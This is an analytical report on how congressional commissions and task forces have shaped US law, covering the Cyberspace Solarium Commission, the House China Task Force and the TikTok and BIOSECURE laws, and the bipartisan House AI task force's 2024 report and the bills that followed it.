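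The commission published its final report in March 2021, with 16 chapters and more draft legislation (NSCAI's *Final Report*). Langevin and Stefanik then added nearly a dozen of its proposals to the House committee's next NDAA (Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC's FY '22 NDAA*). The final version also required the Pentagon to report its actions and spending on the commission's recommendations (AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247*). Congress liked the model enough to create a similar commission on biotechnology in the same law. An analyst at CNAS (2021) called the new commission the law's most consequential technology provision.

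The AI commission mostly proposed research money, training and faster military adoption. Few members opposed those goals, which fit easily into a defense bill. The commission's success therefore doesn't show that Congress would have accepted rules for AI companies if the commission had proposed them.

### What the counts leave out

Supporters of the Solarium commission pointed to its adoption rate. *Congress Poised To Enact Unprecedented Cyber Defense Legislation* (2020), published by the think tank FDD, reported that 25 of the commission's 52 legislative recommendations, or 48%, were adopted. It compared this with a historical rate of about 31% for congressional and presidential commissions not created in response to a disaster. The article gave no source for the historical figure, and its lead author was an adviser to the commission. The comparison also counts only legislative recommendations.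 The commission made 82 recommendations in all, and 25 is 30% of that total, about the same as the historical rate.

A count also gives small and large changes equal weight. By the commission's own descriptions, 11 of the 27 provisions in the NDAA order a study, review or report, four order a plan or strategy, and one extends the life of the commission. Each of these counts the same as the provision that created the national cyber director.

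Some of the studies replaced much stronger proposals. The commission had wanted to require defense contractors to join a program for sharing intelligence about threats, and to require searches of their networks for intruders. The NDAA instead required the Pentagon to assess whether such programs were feasible, and the commission counted both among its 25 successes. Requirements for private companies often take much longer to become law. The commission recommended a national law on reporting cyberattacks, which Congress passed only in 2022, after an attack had shut down a major fuel pipeline.

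Other recommendations would probably have passed anyway. The 2011 task force endorsed a bill on cybersecurity research and standards that the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology had already approved, and a later version became law in 2014. The NDAA for fiscal 2021 had about 50 cyber provisions that didn't come from the Solarium commission, so Congress clearly wanted to legislate on the subject. Third Way's *The Militarization of Cyberspace* found that the number of cyber provisions outside the Defense Department's usual business began rising in the NDAA for fiscal 2020, which Congress passed before the commission reported.

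The adoption rate also depends on what counts as adoption. The Future of Defense Task Force (2023), a House Armed Services panel, counted 14 of its 55 recommendations (25%) as fully or nearly implemented. Including the 34 that agencies or Congress had partly implemented or started raises the rate to 87%.

Even when a recommendation is implemented, the change may not last. *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025) tracked the Solarium commission's 82 original recommendations and counted one as implemented if Congress had passed it, the president had issued an order or someone had taken other definitive action. The share rose from 22% in 2021 to 48% (about 39 recommendations) in 2024, then fell for the first time, to 35% (about 29), in 2025. Ma blamed budget and staff cuts, among other causes, and the Trump administration also closed a cyber intelligence center that the commission had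 wanted to strengthen. The 2015 information-sharing law also expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress at first revived it only temporarily.

The Solarium commission had also recommended that each chamber create a cybersecurity committee and that Congress bring back the Office of Technology Assessment. By 2025 Congress had done neither. Ma found "no appetite" for giving cybersecurity to one committee in either chamber. Congress had likewise adopted many of the 9/11 Commission's proposals for the executive branch but not its proposal for a joint intelligence committee. Members are more willing to reorganize executive agencies than to give up their own committees' power.

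Passing a law doesn't necessarily solve the problem it addresses. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission acknowledged this in its *2021 Annual Report on Implementation* (2021), reserving the word "success" for protecting critical infrastructure from attack. Nobody has shown how many attacks the commission's recommendations prevented.

### Tama's evidence on commissions and crises

Jordan Tama, a political scientist at American University, has done the most systematic research on whether commissions change policy. For *The Impact of National Security Commissions* (2011), he collected data on all 51 commissions that reported on national security between 1981 and 2006 and devised two measures of their impact. He tested statistically whether commissions had more influence if they followed a crisis, were created by the executive branch, or had a narrow mandate. His book, *Terrorism and National Security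 Reform* (2011), adds case studies and more than 200 interviews, which help show whether a reform would have happened without the commission, something a count can't show.

Crises mattered most in determining whether recommendations led to reform. After a disaster or scandal, officials are under pressure to act but often can't agree on what to do, and a bipartisan report gives them a proposal to unite behind. Tama's *Crises, Commissions, and Reform* calls this a focal point. Without a crisis, agencies and interest groups can usually block change.

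Tama's best example is a commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman. In January 2001 it warned of a direct attack on American soil, and the new Bush administration largely ignored it. After the September 11 attacks, Senator Joseph Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote a bill based on the commission's main proposal, which led to the Department of Homeland Security. "If the commission hadn't existed, the department wouldn't exist," a congressional aide told Tama. The aide may have overstated this, but the attacks had improved the chances of a proposal that had barely changed.

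Tama found in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (2011) that more than two-thirds of the commissions he studied issued unanimous reports. He attributes this partly to the time members spend together in private and partly to incentives. Commissioners usually have more influence if their report is unanimous, while members of congressional committees can win publicity by breaking with the others. But Congress's own commissions have generally had less effect than presidents' commissions, with exceptions such as the 9/11 Commission. Congress takes longer to set up its commissions and appoint members, and by then the opportunity for change may have passed.

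The Solarium commission doesn't fit this pattern. Congress created it with a broad mandate, and no single disaster prompted it, yet 25 of its recommendations became law within ten months. Its four legislators and the NDAA may have made up for the missing crisis, or many of the 25 may have been small enough to pass without one. Both explanations are probably true, since the 25 ranged from a substantial reform, the cyber director, to minor feasibility studies.

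In Good Authority's *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion*, Tama also argues that the best commissioners are respected people who no longer hold office. His main cautionary example is President Obama's 2010 commission on the federal debt. Twelve of its 18 members were in Congress, and only 11 of the 18 supported the final plan of spending cuts and tax increases. Sitting members can help pass a commission's proposals, but they can also bring in their parties' disputes. The Solarium commission ran less risk of this because only four of its 14 members were legislators and cybersecurity didn't divide the parties as taxes do.

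### Baird's case for an AI risk commission

On 23 October 2026 Zoë Baird, a former senior adviser at the Commerce Department, called for a new bipartisan commission in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*. She argued that the leaders of the main AI companies were themselves warning of catastrophic risks and asking for regulation, while Congress and the president were far from agreeing on what to do. She wanted some steps immediately, including independent reviewers inside AI companies and government safety reviews. The commission would work out the rest and issue its first report within six months. Its members would include leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, AI developers, public interest groups and independent experts.

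The commission would address four subjects:

- the federal government's role and the technical capacity it needs
- the duties of companies that develop or deploy AI, and how to enforce them
- information sharing among companies, agencies and allied governments
- international agreements, including with China

Under Baird's membership plan, as on the Solarium commission, committee leaders could introduce the recommendations and move them through their own committees. The plan might also avoid the fights over jurisdiction that defeated the idea of a cybersecurity committee. But it could fail as the debt commission did, because members of Congress disagree within and between parties about preemption and safety rules, and committee leaders would be defending their own jurisdictions. A commission with a few legislators and more outsiders would probably work better than one that legislators dominate.

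The record is most encouraging for her first and third subjects. Congress has often accepted advice on how to organize the government, and it agreed, though slowly, on sharing information in the 2015 law. It has been much more reluctant to accept recommendations that impose duties on companies, the subject it would most need help with. The earlier AI commission offers little precedent there because it concentrated on national security and competition with China.

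Six months would be unusually fast. The Solarium commission reported 19 months after the law that created it, and the 9/11 Commission took 20. Baird's main example of speed is a task force convened by the Markle Foundation, which she led at the time. In 2002 the task force took six months to produce a plan for sharing intelligence about terrorism. But it was a private group that needed no law or congressional appointments, and its ideas became law only in late 2004, after the 9/11 Commission took them up. Another of her examples, a commission on the intelligence agencies after the Cold War, urged more attention to terrorism years before the 2001 attacks. Its advice was good but did not prompt enough change in time.

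Baird treats the companies' warnings as a crisis like the end of the Cold War or the September 11 attacks. The warnings are unusual and may weaken the industry's resistance to new rules. But Tama found that the commissions with the greatest impact followed a disaster, scandal or other visible government failure, and the Hart-Rudman commission's warning had little effect until an attack proved it right. An AI commission created before a disaster might therefore achieve little at first but have a plan ready if one occurred.

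Congress would have to create the commission almost immediately to get a report by spring 2027, most easily in a bill it already has to pass. The commission's first recommendations could then reach the Armed Services committees as they write the NDAA for fiscal 2028. If Congress created it later, the commission could still send draft text in batches, as the earlier AI commission did, starting with the proposals its members could agree on.

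## How did a minority party's China task force come to shape law?

A minority party in the House can't schedule votes or chair committees, so its policy groups have even less power than the advisory bodies that Congress creates. In 2020 House Republicans, then in the minority, formed a China Task Force that could only hold briefings and publish advice. Less than three years later its founder was Speaker, and the House had created a select committee to continue the task force's work. That committee's leaders sponsored the 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market.

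### A task force without Democrats

Republican leader Kevin McCarthy originally wanted a panel with equal numbers from each party. According to The Dispatch's *What Can the GOP Get Done With Its New China Task Force?*, his spokeswoman dated the plan to April 2019. The two sides got as far as choosing members, but Democrats backed out in late February 2020. On 7 May McCarthy announced a task force of 15 Republicans.

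Most accounts of why Democrats left come from Republicans. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ICYMI* (2020), Michael McCaul of Texas, who led the task force, said Democrats "just want to focus on the president." Axios' *House Republicans announce new China task force without Democrats* (2020) reported that Democrats had withdrawn without explanation. It also cited a Washington Post columnist's sources, who said Democrats first argued over who would serve and then decided not to take part.

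Democrats had some reason to be wary in an election year. When the task force published its report that September, McCarthy argued that it helped show why "switching the administration would be wrong," according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *China is America's greatest threat, says GOP task force* (2020). A panel split evenly between the parties would have been harder to use for that argument.

The 15 members came from 11 committees, and each co-chaired work on two subjects, such as technology or national security. One member, Mike Gallagher, was also leading the Cyberspace Solarium Commission. The task force consulted more than 130 officials, executives and other experts, partly in classified briefings.

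Its report made 82 findings and 430 recommendations, by the count in Brownstein's *House China Task Force Report Released* (2020). Only 180 of the recommendations called for legislation. Of those, 64% had bipartisan support and a third had already passed the House or the Senate, according to Rep. LaHood's office. The China Task Force (2020) had given priority to bills already moving through Congress. This made its agenda easier to enact, but a later count of enacted recommendations would include bills that didn't need its help.

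### What the new majority added

Republicans won the House in November 2022, and McCarthy became Speaker on 7 January 2023 after 15 ballots. Three days later the House voted 365 to 65 to create a select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), according to LegiScan's *Votes*. The Daily Signal counted 146 Democrats in favor. Tom Cole, who presented the resolution for Republicans, called it "the next logical step" after the task force.

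The resolution, printed in the Congressional Record's *Select Committee on the Strategic Competition* (2023), allowed the committee up to 16 members, no more than seven chosen in consultation with the minority leader. The House later enlarged it to 24. The committee could investigate, hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but it couldn't act on bills. It had to send its policy recommendations to the standing committees by the end of 2023 and any legislative proposal within 30 days of adopting it.

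McCarthy consulted the chairs and senior Republicans of the committees concerned before he set it up. Its lack of legislative authority was "by design," a person familiar with the talks said in *For committee behind TikTok bill, influence may be short-lived*. Pelosi had made much the same concession to John Dingell over climate in 2007, but McCarthy made his before a public fight could start.

McCarthy also had to reassure Democrats. Jim McGovern of Massachusetts worried that the committee might spread conspiracy theories and anti-Asian hatred, but he voted for it after reading the resolution. McCarthy promised that the committee would be bipartisan and said he wanted it to last whichever party held the majority. Gallagher became chair, and Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois was the senior Democrat.

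### The TikTok law

The campaign against TikTok began before the select committee existed. In August 2020 President Trump ordered a ban on the app, which is owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. A court blocked the order, and President Biden revoked it in 2021, according to City Journal. Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi introduced a bill to ban the app in December 2022, while Democrats still ran the House. In 2023 a Senate bill, the RESTRICT Act, drew 26 cosponsors but stalled because critics thought it gave the executive branch too much discretion over foreign technology.

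The Dispatch's *How a Bipartisan Group Overcame the Odds* describes the talks that followed, which took about a year and were mostly private. Majority Leader Steve Scalise asked the select committee to write the first draft and brought in the other committees with a stake in the subject, above all Energy and Commerce, which had jurisdiction. The Justice Department advised on how to write a law that could survive a court challenge, and its officials called Democrats to win their support.

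Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi introduced the bill on 5 March 2024. Two days later Energy and Commerce approved it 50 to 0, and on 13 March the House passed it 352 to 65 under suspension of the rules. One aide called this "the thunder run," because its speed left TikTok little time to organize. The company prompted its users to call Congress, but the many calls, some from young children, angered members and probably lost it votes. Trump came out against the bill on 7 March, but Republicans who supported it said he didn't lobby their colleagues.

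Getting the bill through the Senate was harder, because the chair of the Commerce Committee could have held it up, and the majority leader might not have wanted to spend floor time on a measure that could annoy young voters in an election year. House leaders therefore attached a revised version to a package of aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan, so that senators could stop it only by delaying the aid. The House passed the revised bill, its second vote on the measure, in April by 360 to 58, according to Fortune (2024). The Senate passed the package 79 to 18, and Biden signed it on 24 April, 50 days after the bill was introduced.

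The law barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok after 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline. TikTok briefly shut down in the United States. On 20 January, having just returned to office, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he then extended the pause repeatedly. The law allowed only one extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well under way, so his orders had little basis in its text.

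In January 2026 a group of investors led by Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX took control of TikTok's American business. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the law's 20% limit, and licensed its recommendation algorithm to the new company. John Moolenaar of Michigan, who had replaced Gallagher as the select committee's chair, had already said he was concerned about relying on a ByteDance algorithm. The law produced a change of ownership, but a year late and on terms the president negotiated.

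### The BIOSECURE Act

The select committee's leaders, Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi, also introduced a biotechnology bill that reached the president through the NDAA. The BIOSECURE Act, introduced in January 2024 as a companion to a Senate bill, would stop federal agencies from buying equipment or services from certain Chinese biotechnology companies, or from contractors that used them. The aim was to keep Americans' genetic data away from the Chinese government and reduce the drug industry's dependence on China. The bill named several companies, including the genetics company BGI and WuXi AppTec, which does research and manufacturing for many American drugmakers.

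The House passed a revised version in September 2024, 306 to 81. McGovern led the opposition, arguing that Congress was singling out companies without a fair process. A WuXi affiliate had planned a factory in his district. House and Senate negotiators then left the bill out of that year's NDAA.

In October 2025 the Senate added a new version to its NDAA for fiscal 2026, and Trump signed the final bill that December. The enacted text names no companies. It covers biotechnology companies on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies and others that the White House budget office identifies. The law gave that office a year to publish its list. This answered part of the fairness objection but left the executive branch to decide much of the law's reach.

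The TikTok bill passed much faster than the BIOSECURE Act. TikTok's opponents had a unanimous committee, a determined majority leader and an urgent foreign aid package. The BIOSECURE Act had none of these and took almost two years, but the NDAA gave its sponsors another chance after their first attempt failed. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China Select Committee*, Rush Doshi, a former Biden adviser, and Michael Wessel, a consultant, credit the select committee with giving Congress a "jump start" on the BIOSECURE Act.

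### An uncertain future for the select committee

The TikTok law worsened the select committee's relations with standing committees in some respects. An aide to a standing committee member complained that the select committee "moonlights in stealing our jurisdiction." Some senior Republicans had learned about key recommendations in its main 2023 report from lobbyists. But Roll Call's *China committee eyes supply chain, biotech as Moolenaar takes helm* (2024) reported that lawmakers on other panels had come to rely on the select committee's findings when writing their own bills.

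The House renewed the committee in January 2025 with a new investigative mandate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)*. A year later Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who had opposed the forced sale of TikTok, became its senior Democrat, according to The Star's *TikTok-ban critic with 'economic patriotism' agenda to lead Democrats* (2026).

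The incoming Democratic majority has to decide whether to renew the select committee again. Gregory Meeks of New York, who is likely to chair Foreign Affairs, wants that committee to absorb its work, according to Newtalk's *民主黨重掌美國會 前白宮官員提5大建議籲保留美中委員會* (2026). Moolenaar argued for renewal in a statement from the Select Committee on the CCP (2026), citing competition with China in AI. Doshi and Wessel also want to keep the select committee, but with more attention to American industry, human rights and cooperation with China where possible. They note that some Democratic foreign policy groups that opposed its creation now support keeping it.

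### Did the task force cause these laws?

The task force clearly helped produce the select committee, which had the same founder and whose chair had served on the task force. Its connection to the laws is weaker, because the 2020 report's sections on apps and biotechnology proposed measures quite different from those in the laws.

| Subject | Proposals in the 2020 report | What Congress enacted |
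|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Make companies disclose when an app comes from China or China can access its data | A forced sale or a ban (2024) |
| Biotechnology | Coordinate federal research; simplify rules for agricultural biotechnology | Limits on federal business with some Chinese companies (2025) |
| Semiconductors | Grants and tax incentives for American production | Grants and a tax credit (2022) |

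The law closest to the task force's recommendations is the semiconductor law, which passed while Democrats controlled Congress. McCaul and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, had introduced a bill for semiconductor grants in June 2020, before the task force reported. Congress authorized the program in the NDAA for fiscal 2021 and funded it in 2022. House Republicans voted 187 to 24 against the funding bill.

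A simpler explanation for all three laws is that both parties had already taken a harder line on China. PBS traced the shift to Trump's first term and noted that it continued under Biden. Even McCarthy spoke of a long-standing "bipartisan consensus" about China's behavior when he announced the task force, according to a transcript published by Rev (2020). In the 2023 debate, McGovern listed laws on Hong Kong, Tibet and forced labor in Xinjiang that the House had passed under Democratic control. Democrats cast 155 of the 352 votes for the TikTok bill in March 2024.

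The consensus explains the large majorities better than the timing or the text. Trump's order and the RESTRICT Act both failed although many in each party wanted action. The 2024 bill succeeded because its backers settled the legal and jurisdictional problems before introducing it, with the select committee doing much of that work. Several supporters told The Dispatch that anger over content on TikTok after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023 had also moved members of both parties.

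The consensus and the committee also reinforced each other. ChinaFile's *The Committee that Ended the Age of Engagement?* (2024) suggested that the committee's most important effect might be a more confrontational policy toward China. But that was an effect of the select committee, which had staff and subpoena power, rather than of the task force. McCarthy could still have created a similar committee in 2023 without the task force, and Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi already had a TikTok bill. The task force probably helped the committee start more quickly and easily, but the laws would probably have passed in some form without the task force.

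### How a minority body gains influence

Minority members can use the time before their party wins a majority to write bills. To pass one before then, they need a partner in the majority, as McCaul had in Matsui. A bill that fails can still be useful later, because its sponsors have already heard the main objections. The TikTok ban proposed in December 2022 and the bill that passed in 2024 had different texts, but Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi sponsored both.

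A policy group also trains its members and their aides. Each member of the China task force co-chaired two subjects, which gave relatively junior members responsibility for areas outside their own committees. The task force was also meant to "devise tactics for actually getting bills passed into law," according to a Washington Post description quoted by Vote Smart. Nobody has measured how much the members learned, though several later had a chance to use it.

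A party can agree on a position more easily in the minority, because its members don't have to vote on the details or fund them. For the same reason, the agreement can be shallow. The China task force endorsed semiconductor subsidies in 2020, but most House Republicans voted against the money two years later. The 2011 cybersecurity task force faced a harder test, because its party already controlled the House and its members' committees had to turn the advice into bills.

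In this case, the task force mattered most because it supplied people and an agenda for the next majority. When Republicans took control of the House in 2023, McCarthy became Speaker, McCaul chaired Foreign Affairs and Gallagher led the select committee. All three knew the subject and one another's views on it, so the House could create the committee within days. Another member of the task force, Michael Waltz, became Trump's national security adviser in 2025.

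This kind of influence depends on the party winning a majority while the same people are still in the House. Republicans won the House in 2022 with only four more seats than they needed. The House Democratic commission on AI will have the same opportunity in January 2027, although Democrats and Republicans agree much less about AI than they did about China.

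## What did the bipartisan House task force on AI recommend, and what was enacted?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months many House members wanted to understand a technology that no single committee covered. In April 2023 Speaker Kevin McCarthy and Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries invited professors from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to brief members of both parties. The next month Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Mike Johnson, who became Speaker that October, hosted a dinner for about 60 members with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman testified to the Senate the next day.

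Lieu, one of the few members with a computer science degree, thought Congress needed outside experts. In June 2023 he introduced the National AI Commission Act with Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, and Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat. The bill would have created a 20-member commission, with each party choosing half the members, to review how the federal government regulates AI and propose changes. The commission would have had six months to write an interim report, six more for a final report and another year for a follow-up. No committee voted on the bill, and it died at the end of the 118th Congress. Zoë Baird's 2026 proposal for a commission on AI risk revives much of this idea.

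In the Senate, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held nine private forums on AI with executives, researchers and advocates in late 2023. The forums led to a policy road map in May 2024.

### A task force made by two leaders

Unlike a commission, a task force needed no law, so Johnson and Jeffries could set one up themselves. On 20 February 2024 they announced a Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, with 12 members from each party. They asked it for guiding principles, recommendations and bipartisan proposals, and told it to consult the committees of jurisdiction.

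Johnson chose Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has a master's degree in AI and founded a video game company, as chair. Jeffries chose Lieu as co-chair. The 24 members came from 20 committees, according to *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). Several knew the subject well. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, is a physicist, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, was studying for a master's degree in machine learning. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, chaired the Judiciary subcommittee that handles copyright and patents.

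None of the task force's 12 Republicans chaired a full committee, whereas the encryption group and Paul Ryan's task forces had included chairs. The members Johnson and Jeffries appointed had a wider range of expertise, but none of them could schedule a committee vote on the task force's proposals.

The members consulted more than 100 experts from industry, universities, government and advocacy groups in roundtables and other meetings. They then wrote the report by consensus, according to DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024). The parties had equal numbers of members, so neither could outvote the other. The report could still include a chapter on a subject the members disagreed about, but that chapter would mostly describe the arguments.

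### The report of December 2024

The task force released its report on 17 December 2024, six weeks after the elections. Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024) noted that Republicans would soon control the Senate and the White House as well as the House. The 118th Congress had 17 days left, too few for a committee to take up a new proposal.

Published descriptions of the report differ on its length and number of recommendations. The report's own tally, quoted by Iyer and Hendrix (2024) in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*, is 66 key findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters. Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence* gives the same number of findings and chapters but 85 recommendations. The task force's own figure is the better one to use. Iyer and Hendrix put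 the length at 253 pages, while Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025), in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*, put it at 273. The gap may come from counting the opening pages and appendices.

The report has chapters on the government's own use of AI, preemption, privacy, national security, research and standards, civil rights, education and work, intellectual property, and the authenticity of online content. Other chapters cover open and closed models, energy, small business, agriculture, health care and finance. Many of these subjects match a standing committee, which made it easy to see who should act on each chapter, but no committee had a reason to promote the whole report.

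Seven principles run through it:

- **Identify what is new.** Congress should first ask whether an AI problem is really new or whether existing law already covers it. Fraud is a crime whether or not the criminal used AI.
- **Promote innovation.** Government should help American companies and researchers keep their lead.
- **Protect against risks and harms.** These include accidents as well as deliberate misuse.
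- **Empower government with AI.** Agencies should use the technology themselves, responsibly.
- **Regulate by sector.** Existing regulators should handle AI in the industries they already know.
- **Take an incremental approach.** Congress should legislate in steps and revise its laws as the technology changes.
- **Keep humans at the center.** Policy should take account of AI's effects on workers and others.

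The report's most consequential principle was regulation by sector, which it called "a flexible sectoral regulatory framework". The Food and Drug Administration would judge an AI system that reads medical scans, and banking regulators would judge one that approves loans. Each agency knows which errors are dangerous in its field. The European Union's 2024 AI Act instead sets common rules across industries and adds requirements for high-risk uses.

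Sectoral regulation works well for most everyday uses of AI but poorly for dangers that begin with a general-purpose model, because such a model belongs to no sector. A bank's regulator can examine how the bank uses a chatbot, but it has no clear authority over how the chatbot's developer trained or tested the model. If the same model can also help someone design a weapon or break into a computer network, several agencies have an interest in it, but none is responsible for the developer.

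The members argued for moving in steps because AI changes too fast for any single law to settle the matter. They thought it unreasonable to expect Congress to act on everything immediately (Fox News, *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*). A detailed law written for the models of 2024 might well have been out of date by 2026. But an incremental approach requires Congress to keep returning to the subject, which is hard when so few bills get a vote.

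Many of the 89 recommendations ask Congress or the agencies to support, monitor, encourage or explore something. Others are more concrete:

- Federal agencies should tell people when AI plays a role in government functions that affect them.
- When AI contributes to a highly consequential decision, a person should be involved to find and correct its errors.
- The customers who benefit from new power infrastructure should bear most of its cost. This recommendation responded to the growth of data centers, which can require new power lines and generating plants.
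- Congress should counter the growing harm from deepfakes, realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI, and give victims the tools to respond.
- Congress should keep "robust oversight" of the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons. The task force wanted the House Armed Services Committee to lead with hearings that allowed for members who aren't AI experts, according to The Washington Times (2024).

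### What the members left open

The preemption chapter explains Congress's options in detail but recommends only a study of the federal and state rules that already apply to AI. The members agreed that a federal law could set minimum standards that states may exceed, set standards that states may not exceed, or displace state law on only one question. They did not say which Congress should choose. Both sides could accept a study because it committed neither to a result.

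The task force proposed no licenses, mandatory tests or duty to report accidents for the most advanced models, often called frontier models. The closest it came to these questions was its discussion of open models, which anyone can download and change. It found limited evidence at the time for restricting open models and recommended that the government keep monitoring their risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones. That was a defensible reading of the evidence in 2024, but the task force didn't say what evidence would justify restrictions, so its recommendation gave Congress no way to tell when to act.

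Outside the health care chapter of its report, the task force said little about who is liable when AI causes harm. If a doctor follows a wrong AI diagnosis, the doctor, the hospital that bought the system and the company that built it might each blame the others. The task force recommended supporting the development of liability standards for such cases but did not propose any. It was similarly cautious about copyright. Authors and publishers were already suing AI companies for training models on their work, and the members doubted that Congress needed to act while the courts were still deciding those cases.

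These omissions followed from working by consensus. The task force's 24 members, from both parties, produced a report they could all support partly by setting aside the questions that most divided the House. The encryption group had taken a clear position on its hardest question, but the AI task force took none on preemption or frontier models.

### Supporters and critics

Business welcomed the report, which proposed few new obligations for companies and warned against rules that duplicate existing law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024) said the report closely matched the Chamber's own call for a "sector-specific, risk-based approach" and praised its attention to small businesses.

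Iyer and Hendrix collected 15 reactions from organizations and experts, including the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which had published model legislation in 2023 with binding rules against discriminatory algorithms. The task force agreed that AI could violate people's rights, but it recommended human review, better technical standards, openness about AI's role in decisions and more expertise for existing regulators. Those remedies fell well short for groups that wanted new legal duties that individuals could enforce.

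The Washington Times, by contrast, described the task force as wanting Congress to be more aggressive on national security. Both descriptions fit, since the task force recommended active supervision of the government's own AI and mostly left private developers to existing law. Congress directly controls the Pentagon's budget and can question its officials every year, so oversight there requires no new regulator and provokes little opposition from industry.

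### From recommendations to laws

Congress has enacted several measures that match the report's recommendations, but none clearly originated there. Task force members were often endorsing ideas already in circulation, so a match alone is weak evidence that the report led to a measure.

| Measure | Related recommendations | Outcome by early December 2026 | Likely contribution of the task force |
|---|---|---|---|
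| House Science Committee bills, 2024 | Research resources, testing, education | Died in January 2025; some returned later | Shared members, but the bills came before the report |
| NDAA for fiscal 2025 | Oversight of autonomous weapons | Law, December 2024 | Little |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Help for victims of deepfakes | Law, May 2025 | Little |
| NDAA for fiscal 2026 | Military training and oversight of AI | Law, December 2025 | Possible, but hard to show |
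| American Leadership in AI Act | Many | Not enacted | Direct |

The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology approved nine AI bills in September 2024, three months before the report came out. One, sponsored by Obernolte and Lieu, would have established in law a center for testing AI at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement and technical standards. The Biden administration had already set up an AI Safety Institute there, but a later administration could change or close it without Congress's approval.

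Another of the nine, Eshoo's CREATE AI Act, would have given researchers and students shared access to computing power and data that few universities can afford. The National Security Commission on AI had promoted the idea, and Eshoo introduced the bill in July 2023, before the task force existed. Task force members could still build support for the committee bills in both parties, and their report later stated the bills' general aims, but none of the nine was enacted before the Congress ended.

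The report also could not have had much influence on the NDAA for fiscal 2025, because the House passed the final text on 11 December 2024, six days before the report's release. The law requires the Pentagon to report regularly to Congress on its approval and use of lethal autonomous weapons. The task force wanted this kind of oversight, but Congress had been adding such requirements to defense bills for years.

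The task force more plausibly influenced the NDAA for fiscal 2026. The law added AI to the military's annual cybersecurity training and ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of advanced AI. The task force had recommended more AI training for the military, and two of its members, Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, had served on the Armed Services Committee. But the defense committees had their own staff and had legislated on AI since the 2018 law that created the national security commission, so they would probably have written similar provisions without the report.

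The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the most prominent AI-related law of the period and addresses one of the task force's clearest concerns. The act criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of a person without their consent, including images made with AI. Online platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim.

Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the bill in June 2024. The Senate passed it without objection on 3 December, two weeks before the task force reported. House leaders then put it in a year-end spending package, which collapsed on 18 December for unrelated reasons. The sponsors reintroduced the bill in the new Congress, with the support of Melania Trump, the first lady. The Senate passed it in February 2025, the House passed it in April by 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May.

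The House sponsors, María Elvira Salazar of Florida and Madeleine Dean of Pennsylvania, weren't on the task force. The report may have reassured a few members that action on deepfakes was bipartisan, but the vote of 409 to 2 suggests members needed little reassurance. The law succeeded because it addressed one harm with identifiable victims, and its supporters had finished their text before the report appeared.

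Some of the other recommendations have reached Congress's agenda for reasons other than the task force's report. For example, the September 2026 bill on data center costs addressed a problem that the task force had identified in 2024, but voters' electricity bills probably did more than the report to put it on the schedule.

The Solarium commission did far better with only four legislators, largely because it had draft text ready for the next NDAA. The AI task force had 24 legislators, but its report contained no draft bills. The report came out just before the Congress ended, and the task force lapsed soon afterward instead of continuing under the new Republican majority. Many of the report's recommendations were also too general to enact. It is hard to say, for example, what law would fulfill a recommendation to encourage innovation, whereas Congress can create a cyber director by law.

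### The American Leadership in AI Act

Lieu and Obernolte supplied some of the missing text 16 months later. On 27 April 2026 they introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, which combines more than 20 bipartisan proposals. Nextgov's *Lieu and Obernolte introduce consolidated AI bill package* (2026) describes it as an amalgamation of earlier bills and task force recommendations in six titles:

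1. Standards, testing and evaluation. NIST would promote best practices for transparency, safety and security, but the standards would be voluntary.
2. Research infrastructure, including shared resources for researchers and competitions to solve ambitious problems.
3. The federal government's own use, purchasing and security of AI.
4. Support for workers and small businesses, including research on how AI affects the labor market.
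5. Protection from AI-enabled crime. The bill would strengthen deepfake victims' legal remedies, increase penalties for fraud and impersonation, and support whistleblowers who expose AI risks.
6. Education and AI literacy.

This package is the clearest case of the task force shaping legislation. The task force's two leaders wrote it and said they based it on the task force's work. Much of the content came from elsewhere, as they acknowledged, because many of the bills had their own sponsors and histories. MacKenzie wrote more cautiously in *Representatives Lieu, Obernolte Introduce AI Bill*, for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that the package includes "some recommendations" from the task force. The group supported the bill, calling it a thoughtful proposal for maintaining American leadership.

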